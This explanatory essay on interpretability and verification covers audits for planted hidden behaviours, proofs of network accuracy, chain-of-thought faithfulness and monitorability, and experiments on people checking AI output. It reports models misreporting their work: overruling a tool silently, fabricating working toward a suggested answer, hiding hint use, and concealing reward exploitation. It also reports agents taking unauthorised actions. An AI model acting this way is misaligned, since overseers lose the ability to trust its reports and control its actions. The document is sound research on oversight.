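Even incomplete inspection can reveal faults that checking the answer would miss. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model had been instructed to report results accurately, but it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The habit of silently overruling the tool would produce an error on a harder sum if the tool were right and the model wrong.

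In another case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue, appeared. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Checking each reply would have revealed the wrong language but not its cause.

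The success rate of inspection is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many faults it misses. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AuditBench* by planting the faults themselves. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without extra tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

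With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and raised success to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Tools that read or altered the target's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and one tool, intended to make the target more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. Part of the problem was that the investigator sometimes received good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

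Inspection did better in a test aimed at a single hidden motive. The test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku made to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training, which gave it dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An auditor had to find the motive behind these habits without access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with descriptions of the model's activations and less than 3% of the time without them. When auditors could search the data containing fabricated documents about those biases, a simple search worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

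An audit that finds a hidden motive is therefore valuable, because the researcher can go on to confirm it. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the model is sound. In the Anthropic test, even the better-equipped auditor failed at least 85% of the time to find a motive that was certainly there.

### Turning an account into a proof

An explanation of how a network works can also serve as part of a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs right.

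The researchers then worked out how the networks did it. Each network gives every number a weight and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. Given 12, 10, 40 and 41, a network puts about 77% of the weight on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40. Given 40, 40, 40 and 41, it puts only about 53% on 41, a much narrower majority.

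Each of their proofs has two parts. One is a program, C, that reads a network's weights and calculates a figure. The other is a mathematical argument that this figure can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

C(M) ≤ accuracy(M), for every network M of this design

The simplest program runs the network on every input. Others use knowledge of how the network works to avoid most of that labour.

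| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the internals | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's division into separate paths | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | How the separate paths work | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all the checked inputs that correspond to a more varied input, it must be right on that input too. This saves a factor of about four million, but the proof misses some correct answers. For example, if a network fails on the input (40, 40, 40, 41), the proof can't count (12, 10, 40, 41) as correct, even if the network gets it right.

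The sub-cubic proof relies more on the researchers' account of the network and assumes that everything the account leaves out behaves as badly as possible. A poor account therefore gives a low minimum accuracy, but never a false one. The method is sound in the sense used for certificates, so nobody has to trust the researcher who supplies the account. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in these terms, with a verifier program that takes the network's weights and an account of the network and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The paper also suggests choosing between rival accounts by favoring the one that proves a higher minimum with a shorter calculation, though two accounts could still tie.

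The proof guarantees an average, like the test scores in the first section, but this average covers every possible input instead of a sample. The proof also requires a formal specification, which is easy to write for "the largest of four numbers" but not for a correct bail decision.

The greatest obstacle to proving the accuracy of larger networks is the part of the network that nobody can explain. Suppose a network has 100 unexplained parts, each of which can push its score up or down by 1. If the pushes are random, they will mostly cancel and leave a total of around 10, but a proof has to allow for all 100 pushing in the same direction, for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues met this problem even in networks with a single layer. In one of their proofs, a careful limit on the effect of the unexplained part guaranteed an accuracy of 63.3%, while a cruder limit guaranteed 0.0003%, or about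 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

In a deeper network, later layers can also magnify the errors of earlier ones. The networks in these proofs didn't contain the kind of neurons that Cammarata and Tigges study. More readable neurons should make it easier to find a good account of a large model, but a proof would still have to deal with the weak activity that the account leaves out. Switching that activity off does little harm on ordinary text, but a proof covering every possible text would have to show that it never adds up to a wrong answer.

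## Written reasoning as explanation and as argument

A language model also writes reasoning in ordinary words before or with its answer. Anyone can read this *chain of thought* without examining the network's internals. A reader can treat it as a report of how the model reached the answer, which must be faithful, or as an argument for the answer, which must be valid. An argument is valid here if its steps are correct and support the conclusion.

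Researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, reports how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI, and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems, presented chain of thought as a way to make a model interpretable.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model does two calculations in parallel. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

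When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Tracing showed the same two routes as before, so the reply is an unfaithful report. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add by a different process, so its explanation need not match its method.

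The reply is sound as an argument. Its three steps prove that the sum is 95, and anyone who learned addition at school can check them.

The model wrote that account after answering. Reasoning written before the answer sometimes helps produce it. Haiku, for example, did find the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64. But it can't work out the cosine of 23,423 directly. In one trial, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the tracing found no sign of any calculation.

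In another trial, the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote a cosine beginning with 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. Anthropic describes this kind of reasoning as "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". The true cosine is about 0.76, or 0.92 if the 23,423 is in degrees, so a reader with a calculator could reject the step without knowing how the model produced it.

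### Planted hints

Lindsey and colleagues' tracing gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most tests of faithfulness use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers add something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, see whether it does, and check whether it appears in the model's written reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). They gave models prompts that favoured a particular answer, for instance by putting the right answer in the same position in every worked example. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it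 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each hint, which always pointed to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. This happened 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

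The score also depends on how one decides what counts as an acknowledgment. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same cases both by searching for keywords and by asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by keyword search | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 96.8% | 53.9% |
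| You chose this answer before | 67.9% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| All five | 74.4% | 69.7% |

The gap between the keyword search and the judge is widest for the professor's opinion. A model can mention her opinion and then write what looks like independent reasoning for the same answer, which passes the keyword search but not the judge. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by keyword search and seventh by Sonnet's judgment. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the scoring rule is reported with it.

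Someone who sees only the final reply learns much less. In a rough keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their working and 28.6% of their replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its working and in none of its replies.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that such tests confuse an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. Any short text has to leave out most of what a network computes. When models could write more, they mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The distinction is fair, but for a reader who wants to know whether the hint changed the answer, an omission is as misleading as a lie.

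Even a good score shows only that the model discloses the influences researchers thought to plant. In a real loan file, nobody knows in advance which detail to look for.

### Reasoning too long to do silently

A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything down, so it can easily leave the hint unmentioned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that dangerous cases are different because a task like planning sabotage takes many steps, and if a model needs to write to work them out, they will appear in its written reasoning. METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), using clues that were hard to decipher.

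METR used mathematics questions that a model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was unlikely. A model that got one right when given a clue had almost certainly used the clue. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decipher without writing, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps of working it out.

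This is a looser standard than Young's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 to get 16, later adds 7, and answers 23. The stated source is false, but METR counts the reasoning as faithful in a relaxed sense because every step is written out. That may be enough for a monitor. Given only the question, the reasoning and the reply, OpenAI's o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. But if only one run in 1,000 used a clue, o3 would raise about 38 false alarms for each correct one. METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues reliably, and this may have made the models more likely to disclose that they used them.

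Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested the argument on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model got questions that it could usually answer correctly, with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and often without saying so. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of undisclosed hint-following, 38 percentage points above the baseline. When the models had to calculate the hinted answer, this rate fell close to the baseline for most of them. Opus 4.8 still followed many of these harder hints, but nearly always said so.

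The experiment doesn't show whether the models were unable to use a hard hint silently or just less likely to use one after spelling it out. It did show that the limit of silent reasoning varies between models, so a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another. Most of them needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly needed it.

That limit has also moved. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra can do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without any chain of thought, and that its reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor, though its reasoning is still legible. METR's argument still holds for tasks these models can't do without a chain of thought, but there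 are now fewer of them.

### Right answers with wrong working

None of these tests measures whether the reasoning is good. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines only that question. It uses 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 very hard physics problems, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and AI models separately looked for the first false step in the solutions, and the lead author settled their disagreements.

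Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained an error, or about one in six. Most of these errors did no harm. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were too small to affect the result. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. In one, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but the reason it gave was that the amplitude falls, which is a different property.

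Other errors are harder to attribute to luck. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives x = 73, which is correct. The model must have got 73 some other way, so checking the argument also shows that the written working misreports how the model reached its answer. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) collects olympiad solutions that reach correct answers by flawed reasoning, and most of the flaws are logical fallacies or guesses.

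The opposite case, in which valid steps lead to a wrong answer, is impossible if the starting facts are true, but a reader can mistake a false step for a valid one. All 83 wrong answers in Yeadon and colleagues' collection came with at least one false step. Eight AI models checked the solutions without knowing the right answers, and on average they passed 38% of the flawed ones. The two best, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each passed about one in six of the solutions with wrong answers.

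Checking still helped. About 35% of all the solutions had a wrong answer, but the reported rates imply that only about 9% of the solutions Fable 5 passed had one. The physicists and the AI models that set the standard agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, so some of these "misses" may be debatable.

The checkers did far worse when Yeadon and colleagues gave them the solutions with wrong answers and told them those answers were known to be correct. Fable 5 found fault with 19% of these solutions, down from 83% before. Across seven checkers, there were 177 cases in which a checker had earlier identified the exact false step, and in 98 of these it now passed the solution. Checking an argument is therefore much less useful if the checker starts out assuming that the conclusion is correct.

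### Which reading a decision needs

For a single decision, written reasoning matters more as an argument than as a report, if the argument can settle the question, as a certificate does. The person deciding doesn't have to check the whole argument unaided. Zhang and colleagues describe a reviewer who asks a model for details and tests them against records the model can't alter, such as the room bookings behind a conference schedule. They call this "verifiability without transparency".

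Many high-stakes arguments don't settle the question in this way. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and cites two missed payments and a new job. Both facts are true, but the model was swayed by a note in the file saying that a colleague favoured refusal. If the note had favoured approval, the model might have recommended that instead and cited the applicant's rising income and ten years with the bank. Selecting true facts can make either loan decision look sensible, though it can't prove a false sum. Dhoot and colleagues saw something similar in the open model OLMo 3. After one stage of training, it followed hints less often, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct a derivation that ended at the hinted answer and present it as its own.

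The loan officer can check every fact in such an argument and still not know whether the model chose the facts fairly. If the bank has a fixed rule, she can apply it. Otherwise, she needs to know what influenced the recommendation, and she would learn more about that by removing the note and running the model again than by reading its written reasons.

Judging a model's motives or predicting how it will behave next time requires a faithful report of its reasoning, because a model with bad aims can still write a valid argument. Even an incomplete report can help. In a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI thinks its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught them if it had been running.

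A written plan to deceive is strong evidence against a model, but the lack of one is weaker evidence in its favour. According to Young, Anthropic researchers found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Davies and Bearman add that penalising bad intentions in the written reasoning can teach a model to leave them out while still acting on them. A clean chain of thought is most reassuring when the developers have not trained the model to keep it clean, and when the feared plan is too complicated for that model to work out without writing it down.

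## People as checkers

A written argument helps a doctor or a loan officer only if she can tell a sound one from a flawed one in the time she has. For this reason, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation of a single decision is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that few explanations do.

Their standard is *complementary performance*, in which a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. Beating the person alone is much easier. If a machine is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70%, the doctor can gain 20 percentage points by accepting every answer without checking it. But she then adds nothing to the machine's accuracy, and she accepts its advice even when it is wrong, which is called *over-reliance*.

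A machine whose answers people can verify is useful even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of pictures correctly and a machine that gets only 10% right, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. The person accepts the machine's answer in that 10% of cases and does the rest alone, so the pair gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right. Without the explanations, the person would do better ignoring the machine.

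### Twenty-nine tasks, sorted by hand

Fok and Weld collected 29 decision tasks from 25 papers and sorted them by whether the explanation let people verify the answer.

| Could people verify the answer? | Tasks | Complementary performance? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but people also achieved it without the explanations |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

In 17 of the 21 failures, the explanation showed which features mattered most, in tasks such as predicting reoffending, detecting fraud and treating sepsis. The explanations were heat maps over pictures in two other failures and written arguments in the remaining two. The five successes involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes with a drawn path, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with written arguments that people could probe interactively.

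The table's perfect fit with the theory is a reason for caution, because Fok and Weld assigned the labels themselves and don't describe how. Some of the labels are debatable. Two of the tasks used multiple-choice questions on long texts, with written arguments as help, and Fok and Weld labelled only the interactive one verifiable. It may well have been easier to check, but someone who didn't know the results might have given both tasks the same label.

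They give two reasons why an explanation that merely exposes the machine's reasoning seldom helps. A machine can make a bad decision for a credible reason, so the explanation doesn't alert the person to the error. It can also be right for a bad reason, and then the person may reject a correct answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the problem herself, which saves no time.

The theory draws on a 1986 study in which the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis had groups of people solve mathematical problems. A group needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that member could demonstrate it to the others. Fok and Weld treat the machine as another member of the group. They say that for some tasks, such as assessing loan applications and predicting reoffending, nobody may be able to demonstrate an answer.

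The usual definition of over-reliance is awkward to apply to such tasks. Suppose the machine recommends approving two identical loan applications, and the officer approves both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the officer relied on the machine properly in the first case and over-relied on it in the second, though she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge her strategy, which is appropriate if she follows whichever is more likely to be right, herself or the machine, given what she knows at the time.

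### The price of checking a maze

In five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how much the effort of checking matters. Participants had to find the true exit of a maze from four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Whenever it was wrong, the path it gave went through a wall.

The first experiment compared people who saw only the AI's choice of exit with people who also saw its path highlighted on the maze. On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the path made no difference to over-reliance, presumably because solving the maze was about as easy as checking the path. On 25-by-25 mazes it made no clear difference either, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted one. On 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

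In the second experiment, people got the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on) printed beside the maze. The list contains the same information as the highlighted path, but a reader has to trace each word onto the picture. On medium and large mazes, people with written directions over-relied more than people with highlighted paths, and did no better than people with no explanation.

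The third experiment instead made the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible. If the AI's path crossed a wall, the rest of the path turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that people don't defer to a machine when they can plainly see it is wrong.

In the fourth experiment, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the fifth, people could give up part of their pay for an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for written directions.

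Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people choose whether to over-rely on an AI by weighing the effort of checking against the value of being right. This would explain many earlier failures, in which reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. It also fits an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who forced people to slow down, for instance by making them wait for the AI's explanation. People then accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, and they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

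The maze is an unusually easy test for explanations because every wrong answer came with a path through a wall, while a real system's mistakes don't always leave a visible trace. The participants were also crowdworkers with little at stake. The effect of the bonus suggests that people may check more carefully when more is at stake, but Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to high-stakes decisions.

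### Explanations that persuade

The mistakes were much harder to see in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), by a team that included both Fok and Weld. They ran experiments with 1,626 people on three tasks. In two, people judged whether a beer or book review was mainly positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test.

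Many earlier experiments had used an AI far better than its human partner, so people could improve just by following its answers. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, while people working alone in pilot tests got 85–87% and 67%. People who worked on the reviews earned an extra bonus only if they beat 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

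Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words most influential according to LIME, or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences, based on a test-preparation book.

On all three tasks, the teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not contribute to this. On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence got 89% right, and people who also saw the highlights got 88%. This difference, like those on the other tasks, was small enough to be due to chance. More people rated the AI useful when a human expert had written the explanations, but their decisions were no better.

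These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The reason is clearest in the logic questions, where the researchers wrote an equally concise and confident argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A good-sounding argument was therefore no evidence that an answer was right. Readers could in principle have found the flaw in a wrong argument, but only 2% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed said they used the arguments to check the AI.

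On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes for themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that people learned to distrust the AI after catching a few.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the AI's two leading answers whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the doubtful answers less often, as intended, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. A person who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

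Fok and Weld class the logic arguments as unverifiable. This seems too strong, because an LSAT answer follows from the text and a patient reader can check an argument for it. It is more accurate to say that few people checked the arguments because doing so took as much effort as answering the question, which is consistent with the maze experiments. Whether an explanation is verifiable depends on the reader's time and skill as well as on its content.

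### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Language models write far more fluent explanations than the systems in those experiments did. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared such explanations with the sources behind them. Eighty crowdworkers judged claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. Some workers saw ten Wikipedia passages. Others saw a paragraph in which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) declared the claim true or false and explained why, based on the same passages.

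People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. The explanation seems like the better tool only when the cases where ChatGPT was right are combined with those where it was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
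|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's case for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation judged the claim less accurately than people who saw only the claim, and less accurately than chance. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed a difference. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, and a person who always copied its verdict would have done slightly better than the people who read its explanations and decided for themselves.

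Asking ChatGPT to argue both sides removed most of the over-reliance but also much of the benefit, because ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a false claim. In one example, the claim was that a baseball manager ranked third for career wins. ChatGPT repeated this as fact in its supporting argument but correctly ranked him fifth in its opposing one. A reader without a source could judge between the two arguments only by their tone.

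The comparison between explanations and passages supports Fok and Weld's theory. A passage from a trusted source is one of their main examples of a verifiable explanation, and passages misled people much less than ChatGPT's explanations did. But the last row of the table is a problem for a simple version of the theory. People who saw both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation took about 2.7 minutes per claim, long enough to have read the passages, yet they got only 43% right when ChatGPT was wrong. People who saw the passages alone got 54% right. Each group had only 16 people, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, giving people the evidence to check an answer is not enough, because a confident explanation beside the evidence can change how they read it.

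People who caught a wrong explanation mostly did so because it contradicted itself. For instance, ChatGPT rejected a claim about a man's death in Massachusetts and burial in New York, then gave details that confirmed it. Newer models contradict themselves less often, so the most useful warning sign in this experiment may have become rarer. The retrieved passages were an imperfect substitute for explanations, because they contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims.

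### Adding up the experiments

Each of these experiments used one or a few tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, a person and an AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39 below. When the person was the stronger partner, the combination did better than the person alone, but when the AI was stronger, it did worse than the AI alone. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule a machine.

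The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people working alone, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted ones. But in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so more capable AI has not solved the problem of combining it with people.

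The new analysis also found that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself. Over-reliance would produce the same pattern, because if the AI is usually better than the person, agreeing with it more often will raise her score. The finding therefore needn't contradict Bansal and colleagues. The analysis can't separate this effect from better judgment, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. They also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

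Splitting the work between a person and an AI looked more promising. When each handled different parts of a task, together they did better than people alone and better than the stronger of the two alone.

A 2025 experiment by Ma and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, may be an exception to Fok and Weld's theory. Discussing graduate admissions with a language model improved people's decisions and their judgment of when to rely on the AI, even though there is no way to verify that a university should admit someone. The experiment was exploratory, so it is not enough to reject the theory, but it is a reason not to assume that conversation with a model can help only through verification.

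### When the person makes mistakes too

Classical interactive proofs assume a verifier that carries out every check perfectly. The people in these experiments made mistakes, as did those whom OpenAI gave 45 seconds to judge a solution. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc therefore worked out what a person can safely conclude from a series of checks when both the person and the model sometimes fail.

Their protocol starts from one fixed claim. In each round the person picks a check, the model supplies the details she asks for, and she carries out the check. If it fails, she rejects the claim. If enough checks pass, she accepts it. If she runs out of rounds first, she also rejects it. Rejection here means only that she has not accepted the claim, which may still be true.

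Two numbers determine how much a passed check is worth:

- q, the *false-pass bound*, is the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, whatever the model answers.
- c, the *execution reliability*, is the smallest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

Suppose the claim is false. If the person carries out the check correctly, it passes with probability at most q. If she makes a mistake, the worst case is that it always passes. The chance of a pass is therefore at most

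c × q + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − q)

If a check exposes half of all false claims and the person is right 90% of the time, the chance that a false claim passes is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. With a perfect checker, it would be 0.50. If the person's real reliability is higher than the assumed value c, the true chance is lower, so the formula still gives a safe upper bound.

A false claim survives n checks with probability at most [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bound holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything said so far. The proof requires q and c to hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, but it doesn't assume that the rounds are independent.

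#### A schedule with one conflict

For a conference of ten sessions, the claim that the schedule has no conflicts involves 100 requirements. Ten are about availability, one for each session. The other 90 are two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions, which must not share a room or a speaker at the same time.

The organiser draws a requirement at random and compares the schedule with the records. In the worst case only one of the 100 is violated, so a correct check misses the conflict 99 times in 100, and q is 0.99. With c at 0.9, each pass has a probability of at most

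1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991

She needs 332 random checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%, because 332 is the smallest n for which 0.991ⁿ is at most 0.05. If she uses only one question in five for a random check and chooses the rest based on the conversation, she needs 1,663 questions, because the formula counts only the random checks.

Random sampling is the wrong method here. It is inefficient for the same reason it failed on the 1,000-clause contract, which is that one bad entry makes the claim false. Going through the whole list once takes 100 checks and, with the same reliability, misses a single conflict at most 10% of the time. Going through it twice takes 200 checks and misses the conflict at most 1% of the time.

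#### Freivalds' check

Some checks catch any error at least half the time, however small the error is. The mathematician Rusins Freivalds published one in 1977 for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a model claims that A times B equals C. A person chooses a random column t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times t. If the claim is true, the two always match.

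Take a small case:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model gives 51 instead of 50.

With t = (0, 1), multiplying t by B gives (6, 8), and multiplying that by A gives (22, 50). Multiplying t by the model's matrix gives (22, 51), so the check detects the error. With t = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the check misses the error. Two of the four possible choices of t expose it.

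The same holds for matrices of any size. Suppose the model's matrix has a wrong number in column k. Switching the k-th entry of t between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two results by the size of that error, so the gap can't be zero both times. At least half of all choices of t therefore expose a wrong product, and q is ½.

Zhang and colleagues work through an example of checking a product of 20-by-20 matrices. They want at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at most a 10% chance of rejecting a right one. They assume that the person carries out each check correctly about 99% of the time and the model answers adequately 99% of the time. Under these assumptions, the chance of accepting a wrong product is 6.5% with four checks and 3.3% with five.

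Multiplying the matrices directly settles the question only if the person makes no mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues assume that she gets this longer task right 93.8% of the time. The remaining 6.2% chance of error misses the target. The advantage of the small checks depends on that assumption. If the long multiplication required half as much concentration in their model, she would get it right 96.6% of the time and would not need the checks. At this size, five checks still take three-quarters as much arithmetic as direct multiplication. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, they would take about one sixty-seventh as much.

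#### Why more checks reject more true claims

Even a cautious person has reason to limit the number of checks, because each extra round gives a true claim another chance to fail, as with the program that checks each proof eight times. The model may cite the wrong record, or the person may misread the right one. If the model answers adequately with probability a, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ, a lower bound that shrinks as n grows.

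With q = ½, c = 0.9 and a model that always answers adequately, the two guarantees move like this:

| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 90% |
| 3 | 17% | 73% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 35% |

No row meets both targets in the matrix example. More rounds can't fix this, so the only remedy is to make each check more reliable, for instance by showing the two records side by side or providing a calculator. For the conference schedule, with 332 random checks at the same reliability, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim would be almost zero.

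The problem is worse when time is fixed, because a person who does more checks has less attention for each. The limit on false acceptance therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejection sets a maximum. Sometimes the minimum is above the maximum, so no number of checks meets both limits. In the matrix example both are five, so only five checks will work.

#### Where c comes from

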